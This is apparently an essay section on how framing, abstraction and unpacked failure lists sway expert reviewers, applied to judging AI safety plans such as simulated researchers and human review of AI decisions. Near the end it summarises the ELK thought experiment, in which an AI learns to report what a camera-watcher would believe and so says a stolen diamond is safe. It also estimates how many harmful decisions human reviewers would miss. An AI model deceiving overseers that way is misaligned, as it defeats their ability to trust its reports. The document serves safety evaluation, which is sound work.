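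Some experts seem to resist framing effects. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, doctors and patients' representatives predicted whether people in intensive care would survive their hospital stay. Their score was the chance of telling a random survivor from a random patient who died, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the question asked about dying instead of surviving, the representatives' score fell from 0.69 to 0.56, while senior physicians' fell from 0.85 to 0.79. The scores of residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training, barely changed. The samples were too small to measure these drops precisely, but the experiment comes closer than most to measuring scrutiny because it recorded whether people were right as well as whether their answers changed.

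Intensive-care doctors also have the advantage of soon learning whether their patients lived. A reviewer who approved a safety plan for emulated researchers in 2026 might wait decades to find out whether it worked, and would never find out if nobody tried it.

Training may help too. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that statistics lessons reduced several framing effects among students in Argentina, but less consistently among residents. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, people who already knew the disease problem showed less framing than people who didn't. Philosophers who knew about framing showed no such benefit, so familiarity may help only when people recognize the particular problem, and a reviewer can't rely on such recognition when the plan is new.

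A larger framing effect can also be a sign of knowledge, because researchers who know how rarely a finding applies to everyone have good reason to notice a missing qualification. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), psychologists and biomedical researchers read conclusions from their fields, some written as generics, which are sweeping statements without numbers, such as "therapy reduces anxiety". They thought these claims less credible and less general than laypeople did, and reacted more strongly to the differences between generics and other wordings. Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople in how general they thought the claims were.

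A safety specialist who approves the concrete version of a plan and rejects the vague one might be responding sensibly to what the vague one omits, which complicates any test of Armstrong's claim. Kühberger separates framing that keeps the facts the same from framing that emphasizes different considerations, and different answers are easier to defend in the second case. A house and a simulation differ in more than emphasis, so reviewers have to establish whether the two plans are equivalent before they can call a difference in judgement a bias.

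### General principles and particular cases

Experiments on the abstract/concrete paradox, in which people endorse a principle in general but reject it in a particular case, come closer to the contrast between vague and detailed plans. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. When asked in general terms, 86% of participants said that nobody in such a universe could be fully morally responsible. Other participants read about a man in this universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these participants, 72% held him fully responsible.

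A court can face the same conflict. It may consider whether a law is constitutional in general terms or in the case of one person the law affects. A hypothetical judge might agree that courts should never order a public hospital to buy drugs outside its approved list, but then want to order such a drug for a particular sick child.

*Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox* (Struchiner, Almeida and Hannikainen, 2020) tested both laypeople and professional judges. Both groups sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same question, depending on whether they considered it abstractly or through a concrete case. Empathy seemed to affect how people decided concrete cases more than it affected the standards they professed. The researchers also showed participants the abstract and concrete versions together or one after the other, to find out whether people would stand by the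 difference. No single pattern emerged, so it is hard to say which answer the judges would have considered mistaken.

A formalist legal tradition, which teaches judges to apply rules as written, might protect them better against framing effects. Bystranowski and colleagues (2021), in *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?*, tested this by comparing results from Poland and Brazil, whose legal traditions differ in how formalist they are. They found no significant differences between the countries, including among legal professionals, and concluded that the paradox is robust in law. This result doesn't show that the effects are equal in the two countries, but it gives no support to the idea that a formalist tradition protects judges.

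These experiments show that experts can accept something in general that they would reject in a particular instance. Armstrong suspected this, but he also suspected that the concrete judgement is the better one, which the experiments don't show. A judge who sympathizes with one child may forget the other patients the hospital could have treated with the money. Likewise, a panel reading about researchers locked in a house may object mainly because it feels sorry for them. That sympathy could be a good reason to reject the plan, but it isn't evidence that the researchers would fail to solve the problem.

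The paradox also differs from the original claim in what people are judging. A legal principle is meant to cover many cases, so a judge can learn from one case that it is too broad. "Simulate researchers for ten years" describes a single project. A more concrete description may still reveal a problem, but usually by adding a fact about how the project would work, such as who can edit the researchers' minds.

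### Failures missing from the list

Abstract descriptions often leave out the ways a plan could fail. Psychologists have studied this omission directly, and their explanation of Armstrong's observation does not depend on construal-level theory.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

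P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a reviewer is judging whether a plan for a ten-year simulation of researchers will fail or succeed. If "the plan fails" has a support of 2 and "the plan succeeds" has a support of 6, the reviewer puts the chance of failure at 2/(2 + 6), or 25%.

Now suppose someone unpacks the failures, replacing the general category with a list of its members. The plan might fail because the researchers' values drift, because their information becomes outdated, because the operators interfere, or for some other reason. Each item reminds the reviewer of evidence that the word "fails" did not. If the supports for the four items are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, they add up to 4, and the reviewer's estimate of the chance of failure rises to 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, even though the plan hasn't changed.

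The formula applies equally to success and failure. An advocate could unpack success into several ways the researchers might make progress, and if that doubled its support from 6 to 12, the chance of failure would fall back to 25%. Listing failures alone therefore improves the estimate only if the reviewer was underestimating failure to begin with.

One of the earliest demonstrations of framing effects in experts involved mechanics. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might not start. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Other participants saw a version with some branches removed, and they should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems".

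Both students and mechanics moved only some of the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems". In one comparison, students put 14% of failures there, though the answers of those who saw the full tree implied about 47%. Mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience put 22% there, when they should have put about 44%. Expertise helped, since the mechanics noticed more of what was missing. But they still left out about half of the probability, even though they must have known that starters and ignitions break.

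Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by dividing probability evenly among the categories they are shown and then adjust too little. With fewer branches, each one starts with a larger share. Participants may also have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the important causes. A safety plan whose risk section has three headings could mislead a reviewer in any of these ways, though trusting the author to have included the important risks is quite reasonable if the author is competent and honest.

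Redelmeier, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found a similar effect in diagnosis. They gave 59 Stanford doctors a description of a woman with abdominal pain. One group assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other group's list included three more diagnoses as well as "none of the above". Those three diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69%, although they covered exactly the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

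Another experiment in the same paper shows that unpacking can make probability estimates too high. Doctors in Tel Aviv read about a patient admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. A review panel could make the same mistake if it asked a psychologist about quarrels, an engineer about hardware and a security specialist about tampering, and added their answers. Each specialist would be comparing a vivid failure with a vague alternative, so the total would probably be too high.

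Lawyers show the effect when they forecast case outcomes. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, questioned practising lawyers, some of them about Paula Jones's lawsuit against President Bill Clinton. These lawyers thought the case more likely to end without a jury verdict when the description listed ways this could happen, such as a settlement or a dismissal. All of them would have known that lawsuits often settle, so knowing about a possibility is evidently not enough to give it its full weight.

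But a list can also lower an estimate if it names unlikely members of a category, as Sloman and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease in general. "Any other disease" includes heart disease and cancer, which kill far more people, but the list draws attention to less common causes. In the simulation plan, a reviewer who reads "the plan fails because of a meteorite strike, a forged electricity bill or anything else" may think of less evidence for failure. If the support for failure drops from 2 to 1.5, the estimate falls from 25% to 20%.

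A long risk section full of exotic dangers can therefore make a plan look safer. The author may not intend this, since unusual failures are interesting to write about and ordinary ones can seem too obvious to mention. Reviewers would do better to start with the failures that have ruined similar projects, and not to treat the list's length as evidence of its quality.

Support theory offers a simple explanation for the different reactions to Armstrong's two plans. Reviewers quickly think of likely failures for the familiar house, but of far fewer for the simulation. If this is the main reason for the difference, giving reviewers a list of the simulation's likely failures should make them about as critical as the house does, without their having to imagine a house. This remains an inference, because the mechanics, doctors and lawyers estimated probabilities for possibilities they already understood,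 whereas a reviewer of a simulation plan may also have to discover what the possibilities are.

### Forecasts by AI researchers

The wording of a question can also greatly change AI researchers' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116.

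An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. But the 2023 forecasts put these two milestones 69 years apart. The gap was also large in earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

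Part of the gap between the two sets of answers may come from what respondents had just been thinking about. Those who estimated when all occupations would be automated had first considered particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. This resembles unpacking, because a concrete job brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. A single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date for all of them. Respondents may also have read "occupation" as including things they didn't count as tasks, such as a priest's standing with a congregation. Because different people answered the two questions, the survey can't show how many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

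The form of the answer also affected forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. The second form produced later forecasts. For example, someone might name 2045 as the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, but give only a 30% chance when asked how likely it is to happen by 2045.

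AI has advanced enormously since 2023, so these dates are no longer useful as forecasts. They are still good evidence that people who work on AI can give very different answers to questions that should have nearly the same answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both forms of answer again with AI researchers and the public, but it asked about conscious experience in AI and did not repeat the comparison between tasks and occupations. Its results also show that the choice between median and mean matters. When AI researchers had to name a year in predicting their own profession's view, the median answer was about 2050, but a few very late dates raised the mean to 2074.

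The timing of a safety plan often depends on forecasts like these. If a committee of emulated people has to be ready before the AI system it will supervise, a reviewer needs one date for brain emulation and another for the system. The reviewer could easily take the first date from a survey about tasks and the second from a survey about occupations, and conclude that there are decades to spare when the gap comes only from how the questions were worded.

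## How evaluators rate proposals described abstractly or in detail

A few experiments come close to testing Armstrong's claim by asking people to rate a proposal described either abstractly or concretely. Most of them concern business ideas. Professional investors preferred the concrete pitches, which is the opposite of what we would expect if abstraction made experts uncritical.

Nearly all of these experiments measured how much people liked a proposal or would pay to support it. They did not count the flaws people found, so they are only indirect evidence about scrutiny.

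### Reasons to want a product and instructions for using it

Falchetti, Cattani and Ferriani (2022), in *Start with “Why”, but Only if You Have to*, ran four experiments on pitches for new products. In the first two, people watched eight slides about TrackMee, a wristband that monitors the wearer's body during exercise. The two versions of the pitch differed only in the product slide. The "why" version listed benefits, such as training like an elite professional, avoiding exhaustion and improving one's diet. The "how" version listed the steps of buying the wristband on the website, putting it on, starting to exercise and listening for warning sounds.

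Study 1 tested members of the public, and Study 2 tested professional investors who had made an average of 31 investments. Their score for the idea, from 2 to 14, combined how much they liked it with how interested they were in learning more.

Studies 3 and 4 used a short text about SunLamp, a $300 lamp that imitates the daily cycle of natural light. Members of the public could donate part of a ten-cent bonus to the lamp's development. Innovation managers, recruited through an Italian business school, imagined having €20,000 to invest in it.

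| Study | Evaluators | Measure | "Why" version | "How" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 members of the public | Attractiveness, 2 to 14 | 9.73 | 8.56 |
| 2 | 59 professional investors | Attractiveness, 2 to 14 | 6.36 | 7.76 |
| 3 | 138 members of the public | Donation out of 10 cents | 2.44 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 72 innovation managers | Imagined investment out of €20,000 | €5,777 | €8,815 |

These differences are medium-sized, with d between about 0.45 and 0.65, and all are statistically significant, though the investors' result only narrowly. If the two pitches were equally appealing, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the investors' about 4% of the time. Small experiments with medium-sized effects have often replicated poorly in this field, so the true differences may well be smaller. The experts also differed from the public in ways other than expertise. For example,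 they were unpaid and recruited by email, while the public participants were doing paid online work.

Falchetti and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that novices think about new ideas abstractly, experts think about them concretely, and people prefer messages that match how they are already thinking. This explanation relies on construal-level theory, which has replicated badly. The study's data only partly support the explanation. Members of the public rated the lamp as more useful after the "why" version (4.91 out of 7, against 4.31), which may explain their larger donations. Managers rated it about equally useful after both versions, so perceived usefulness didn't explain the difference in their investment, and neither did their emotions.

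A simpler explanation is that the two versions contained different information. Somebody who has never thought about indoor lighting may learn only from the "why" version that a lamp could help them sleep, whereas investors can usually work out such benefits for themselves. The "how" slide for the wristband added little, because everyone had already read on another slide that it charges itself and gives warning sounds. Investors may have marked the "why" version down for promises like "super accurate insights", which sound like advertising.

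The researchers' check on the wristband slides fits this reading. They asked 72 other people to rate the slides from 1 (very concrete) to 7 (very abstract). The "how" slide averaged 2.64 and the "why" slide 3.53, so even the slide meant to be abstract fell on the concrete side of the midpoint. The question also described "abstract" as a focus on ultimate benefits. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to benefits and instructions than of how they respond to abstractness in general.

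Even so, the results count against a simple claim that abstraction persuades experts. Safety specialists might be as unimpressed as the investors by a plan that promises humanity decades of careful research before it has to rely on powerful AI. But they might also be too impressed by a "how" version. Someone could describe the simulation plan as choosing fifty researchers, starting the program, waiting ten simulated years and reading their report. Those steps are concrete and sound feasible, but they leave out value drift and the question of who can edit the researchers' minds.

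### Radical ideas and unfamiliar technology

The public may also prefer concrete pitches when an idea is very new. *Radically concrete or incrementally abstract?* (Falchetti, Cattani and Ferriani, 2024) compared modest improvements with more radical products. In the first experiment, 132 Italian business students read about either the lamp from the earlier study or a robot lamp with mirrors that direct sunlight around the home. On a scale from 2 to 14, the ordinary lamp scored higher with the "why" version than with the "how" version (9.79 vs. 8.41), while the robot lamp scored higher with the "how" version (10.47 vs. 9.35).

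In the second experiment, 195 people who had invested in crowdfunding received a 20-cent bonus and could put some of it towards either the wristband or a T-shirt that analyses sweat and changes colour. The published statistical model implies that 74% supported the wristband after the "why" version and 51% after the "how" version. For the T-shirt, the figures were 43% and 60%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not preregister either experiment, and they excluded 62 of the 194 students for failing an attention check. They also used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With two-tailed tests, neither preference for the concrete version of a radical product would be statistically significant, although the contrast between radical and ordinary products would be.

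The 2022 paper presented the lamp and the wristband as novel ideas, but the 2024 follow-up uses them as examples of incremental ones. The public's preference for "why" may therefore apply only to small improvements on familiar products. Simulating researchers for ten years is a much stranger idea than a T-shirt that analyses sweat, so if the pattern is real, laypeople should like the plan better when they read its steps.

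Managers responded in a similar way to technologies they knew little about. *Quantum leaps or baby steps?* (Mount, Baer and Lupoli, 2021) reports two experiments. Savat (2021) describes them for a general audience in *Study: Shifting mindset increases managers' willingness to invest in new technology*. The first involved 300 senior decision-makers at organizations exploring quantum key distribution, which uses quantum physics to keep communications secret. In the second, nearly 500 managers imagined running a taxi company that could buy self-driving cars. Some read detailed information about the cars, while others read only about the taxi industry. They then answered either "why" questions, meant to prompt abstract thinking, or "how" questions, meant to prompt concrete thinking.

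People who knew less about the technology were less willing to invest, but this depended on whether they were thinking abstractly or concretely. Abstract thinking made an unfamiliar technology seem stranger and riskier, and concrete thinking made it seem more useful. Armstrong suspected that abstract thinking has the opposite effect on people judging simulation plans.

Baer, one of the researchers, presents the greater willingness to invest as managers getting better at recognizing valuable ideas. The experiments can't show that, because nobody established whether the self-driving cars were a good purchase for the imaginary company. A manager who has just worked out how to introduce the cars may have stopped asking whether to buy them. Similarly, asking a review panel "How would we run this simulation?" may lead its members to plan the simulation instead of evaluating it. "How would this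 simulation go wrong?" is just as concrete but keeps them looking for flaws.

### Concrete wording and meaningless equations

The pitch experiments changed both the information and the wording. In a 2010 experiment, Hansen and Wänke tried to change only the wording. They asked 46 people to judge whether trivia statements were true. One concrete statement was "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River", and the abstract version was that the Roe is a tributary of the Missouri. People thought the concrete statements were more likely to be true, with an effect size of 0.48.

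Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with about ten times as many people. They preregistered their analysis and consulted Hansen about the materials. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), 246 students rated the concrete statements 3.57 on average and the abstract ones 3.54. In an online sample of 220 people, the averages were 3.66 and 3.63. The effect sizes were 0.08 and 0.11, and neither was statistically significant. A very small effect remains possible, but the results rule out one as large as 0.23.

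When the facts stayed the same, concrete wording barely affected whether people believed a statement. This also suggests that the medium-sized effects in the pitch experiments came mainly from the information rather than the wording. The comparison isn't exact, because replacing "flows into" with "is a tributary of" is a much smaller change than rewriting a whole plan, and believing a fact about a river is different from supporting a project.

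Readers can also give a proposal credit for details they don't understand. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one randomly chosen abstract, with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract. The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

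| Field of degree | People | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

The average advantage across all 200 people was 4.7 points. It was statistically significant among graduates in the humanities and social sciences and in the "other" group, but not among science graduates. The sample included only 16 medical graduates, too few to show whether medical training helps. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation and gave it the benefit of the doubt, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

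A formula is abstract in one sense, but it looks like detail. Suppose the simulation plan included an equation for the rate of value drift, with no way to measure any of its terms. Reviewers would learn nothing from it about whether the researchers' values would change, but a panel of lawyers and policy specialists might still find the plan more rigorous. To catch this, the panel would need at least one member who could see that the equation was uninformative, and the others would have to be willing to ask about it.

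### What reviewers notice after someone carries out an idea

We can't tell from these experiments whether the evaluators were right, because nobody built the product or tried the plan afterwards. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) provide a rare comparison of reviewers' opinions of research ideas before and after somebody carried them out.

The ideas were for language model projects in areas such as safety, coding and social bias. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 24. Each of 43 researchers received one idea at random from their preferred topics and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could adjust the experiments but not the central method, and wrote up the results in a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their scores,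 out of 10, with the scores earlier reviewers gave the ideas before the projects were carried out.

| Score | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects that final difference was not statistically significant. The agent is far behind current systems, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do now. It is more relevant to someone reviewing a safety plan, because it shows how experts misjudged ideas on paper.

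Reviewers who had only the proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." The later reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on simpler ones. They also raised problems that the first group had almost entirely overlooked, including missing comparisons with established methods, heavy computing requirements and results that might not apply elsewhere. A careful reader could probably have anticipated some of these problems, such as the computing requirements, from the proposal alone.

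The researchers who carried out the ideas found problems too. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Six others proposed having people judge the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The original reviewers of one of these six had been excited by its plan to recruit native speakers of different languages, and a later reviewer complained that they were missing. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the main result. Another idea was so vague that the person assigned to it had to invent the method, and Si and colleagues dropped that project from the study.

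Scores on paper also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. With so few projects, these figures can't rule out a moderate positive relationship. But they do show that the scores of individual human ideas changed a lot even though the average stayed steady, with some ideas turning out better than reviewers expected and others worse.

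Si and colleagues did not vary how abstract the descriptions were, so their study doesn't test Armstrong's explanation. The later reviewers had experimental results as well as more detail, and rewriting a safety plan can't produce results. The study does show that experts can overlook serious problems in short projects in their own field. A ten-year simulation would be harder to judge, and nobody could run it first to check their judgment. But someone could attempt a small part of it, such as writing the rules for when the operators may pause the program, and report where they got stuck.

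### Experiments on descriptions of AI

No published experiment seems to have shown people abstract and concrete versions of the same AI safety plan, or counted the valid flaws they found in each. The closest studies vary how they describe AI's dangers, principles for its behaviour, or instructions for testing it.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about a risk such as deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some described one victim, and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Both increased concern about AI, but the stories about one victim increased it more, apparently because they were more vivid. Sympathy for the researchers in Armstrong's house could sway a panel in the same way.

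People may also agree too easily with general principles for AI. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that most people will accept a principle such as "respect autonomy", perhaps without having seriously considered it. It proposes making them choose between competing principles to test whether their agreement predicts what they would decide in a concrete case. This is close to Armstrong's suspicion, but it is a proposed experiment, not a result.

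*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) comes closer to studying scrutiny. Red-teamers look for weaknesses in an AI system by trying to make it do something harmful, and the paper uses simulations to examine how their instructions affect the amount of harm they elicit. Instructions that name a risk very precisely may confine the search to that risk, while very broad ones may give red-teamers too little to work with. A concrete safety plan could similarly narrow a panel's search. For example, members who read about a house with ten bedrooms and one kitchen may examine the living arrangements closely but never ask who controls the computers.

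## How to rewrite an abstract plan as a physical one

Rewriting a plan as people, places, machines and hours takes seven steps.

1. State what the plan must deliver.
2. Underline each word that stands for unspecified work, such as "simulate", "idealized", "oversee" or "verify".
3. Replace each underlined word with who does the work, where, with what, for how long, and who checks it.
4. Find a physical equivalent, which ordinary people could carry out with ordinary means.
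5. List what the equivalent keeps from the original plan and what it loses.
6. Look up how similar arrangements have fared.
7. Carry each flaw back to the original plan and ask whether the plan escapes it.

Each step can go wrong, usually in a way the reviewer can spot. A plan as short as "humans review the system's decisions", where the system is a powerful AI, is enough to show how.

### Working through "humans review the system's decisions"

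It is easy to write a plan that names an activity, such as reviewing decisions, but omits the result it has to deliver, perhaps that no more than one seriously harmful decision a month takes effect. One way to catch this mistake is to imagine that everybody does exactly what the plan describes and ask whether the danger could still occur. Here it could, because people might review every decision a week after the system had acted on it.

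"Humans" and "decisions" need underlining as well as the more obvious "review". People tend to notice jargon and overlook plain words. If two readers fill in the details separately, their disagreements will show which words they missed. For example, one may assume that the reviewers can block a decision, while the other assumes that they read a log afterwards.

Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, which requires about 42 full-time reviewers working eight-hour days. Even this is optimistic. If the system also runs at weekends, and each reviewer manages six hours of real reviewing a day, five days a week, the plan needs 78 people. If each decision takes 20 minutes to understand instead of two, the original estimate rises from 42 reviewers to 417.

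At this step, reviewers may invent figures that suit their opinion of the plan. Someone who dislikes it might guess 20 minutes where someone who likes it would guess two. Reviewers can guard against this by marking every figure as stated, calculated or guessed. If changing a guess within a reasonable range would change the verdict, the reviewer hasn't found a flaw yet and should ask the author for the figure.

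A physical equivalent could be an insurance office where 42 clerks approve claims for car repairs, spending two minutes on each claim. Ordinary claims come from thousands of unconnected drivers, but the AI system's decisions all come from one source. In the equivalent, a single chain of garages should therefore send in all 10,000 claims, write the descriptions, take the photographs and remember every refusal. Otherwise the comparison would leave out the feature that makes the plan hard, and the plan's author could fairly object. A bad equivalent can also make a sound plan look foolish.

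The office example keeps the volume, the pace and the reliance on evidence that the other side supplies. It leaves out the difficulty of the material, since a dented door is easier to judge than a change to a power grid's control software. It also adds a motive to deceive, because the garages want money, whereas the AI system may have no wish to deceive anyone. Someone who lists only the similarities or only the differences has usually already made up their mind.

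Looking up similar arrangements means finding out how well people spot rare problems among many harmless cases. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much like luggage screeners. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Suppose one decision in a thousand is harmful, or ten a day. Each of the 42 reviewers would check 238 decisions a day and see a harmful one about every four working days. At a 30% miss rate, three harmful decisions would take effect each day, or about 90 a month, while the plan allows one a month.

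Judging a decision differs from finding a hammer in a picture, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Searching for precedents also tends to turn up disasters, because people write about those. If every case on the list failed, the reviewer should look for offices where nothing went wrong.

The last step separates flaws in the plan from flaws in the comparison.

| Flaw in the insurance office | Does the AI plan escape it? |
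|---|---|
| Clerks miss rare frauds | Not by default. Planting fake harmful decisions might keep reviewers alert. |
| The garages learn which claims get through | Only if the system never learns the verdicts, which would also stop it learning from honest corrections. |
| Clerks see only the photographs the garages send | Only if reviewers can check the facts for themselves. |
| Drivers wait weeks for their cars | Yes, if the decisions can wait. A power grid can't. |
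| Clerks go easy on a garage owner they drink with | Mostly, though people can grow fond of an AI system too. |

An objection that makes sense only for garages is a sign that someone has skipped this step and treated every row as a refutation. The flaws that survive can be used to improve the plan as well as to reject it. For instance, the same 333 hours would allow 40 minutes for each of the 500 most dangerous decisions. A person or program would then have to pick out those 500, so "pick out" is the next phrase to underline.

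### When a changed verdict reveals bias

A panel might approve "humans review the system's decisions" and then reject the version with 42 clerks. The change in verdict shows bias only if the two descriptions match in every respect that matters to the judgement.

It can be hard to tell whether a description adds information to the original plan. If the plan gave both the 10,000 decisions and the two minutes, the 42 reviewers follow by arithmetic. A panel member who changes their mind on reading "42" had failed to work out something the plan implied, which is a forgivable lapse in scrutiny. If the plan gave no numbers, the 42 is new information, and a panel member who changes their mind has learned something, provided the figure is right.

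Sher and McKenzie (2006) explain in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* how logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so somebody who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it used to be full. Similarly, an author who writes that reviewers "catch 70% of harmful decisions" probably thinks that 70% is good, and one who writes that they "miss 30%" probably doesn't. A panel that reacts to the difference may be responding sensibly to a hint about the author's opinion. The hint disappears if the panel knows that the wording was chosen by a coin toss.

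The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that it can be rational to respond differently to two descriptions even when one knows they describe the same thing. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter to a goddess before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon may prefer following the goddess's will to failing his people, and prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, while knowing that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Each description brings out reasons that the other leaves in the background. Under standard decision theory, such preferences would be inconsistent because they rank the same act both above and below failing his people.

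Bermúdez's argument is more convincing for values than for facts. A reviewer may have good reason to see ten years in Armstrong's house as both a gift of uninterrupted time and imprisonment. But the chance that 42 people catch a harmful decision doesn't depend on what anyone calls them. A panel should therefore judge whether a plan would work separately from whether it would be right to carry it out.

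It should also ask anyone who changes their verdict to name the fact responsible. If that fact appears in both versions, the member probably read one of them carelessly. If it appears only in the concrete version, it is a good reason to change the verdict only if it also holds for the original plan, and not just for the insurance office. A member who can't name a fact has probably responded to the wording.

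### Related methods

Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Be Specific* (2012) treats moving from general statements to particular examples as a skill people can practise. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur, wrote a series of LessWrong posts about the same skill in 2019. When someone claims that Uber exploits its drivers, Shapira asks for one driver and what happened to that driver. Startup founders should likewise be able to describe how their product helps one particular customer. Many can't, which suggests that their idea is emptier than it sounds.

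A single example is a good test of whether a claim means anything, but it can miss problems of scale. One reviewer spending two minutes on one decision is a specific example, and it shows no problem. The problem appears when the rewriter multiplies by 10,000, because reviewing that many decisions would take more than 300 hours.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, tests proposals with a two-role game. Its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, imagines an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through cameras, which a thief could fool, so they want the AI to tell them whether the diamond is there. A "builder" proposes a way to train it, such as rewarding correct answers in cases where people are sure of the truth. A "breaker" looks for a way the training could go wrong. For example, the AI might learn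 to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. It would then answer correctly throughout training, but would still report that the diamond was safe if a thief stole it and taped a photograph of it over the lens. The builder then has to revise the proposal, and the breaker looks for a flaw in the new version.

The breaker only has to show that this failure is consistent with everything in the proposal, not that it is likely. That standard suits researchers who want a method that would still work on a far more capable system. It is too strict for most practical plans, since insurance offices, hospitals and airports would all fail it. Someone rewriting a plan could still borrow the idea of having another person attack it, because authors seldom attack their own proposals very hard.

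Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more thorough method from safety engineering, used in aviation and other high-hazard industries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to the most advanced AI systems. The developers of these systems mention workshops and expert discussions in their safety frameworks but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. In STPA, the analyst starts with the losses that people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each process, including the commands they give and the feedback they receive. The last steps are to ask how each command could become unsafe and what could cause that.

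STPA offers four prompts for finding unsafe commands. Take the command "a reviewer blocks a decision":

- The reviewer doesn't block a harmful decision.
- The reviewer blocks a decision that was needed, such as one to cut power to a burning building.
- The block arrives after the system has acted, or in the wrong order relative to other commands.
- The block ends too soon or lasts too long. It might lapse overnight, for example, while the reviewer is waiting for an answer.

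The comparison with an insurance office brings to mind the missed fraud and the delay, but not a block that lapses overnight. An analogy suggests only the failures of the familiar thing, whereas the four prompts apply to every command, whether or not anyone has seen it fail. Applying them takes time. In a Google pilot that Mylius describes, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. They made that judgement in hindsight, but if it is even half right, the analysis was worth the time.

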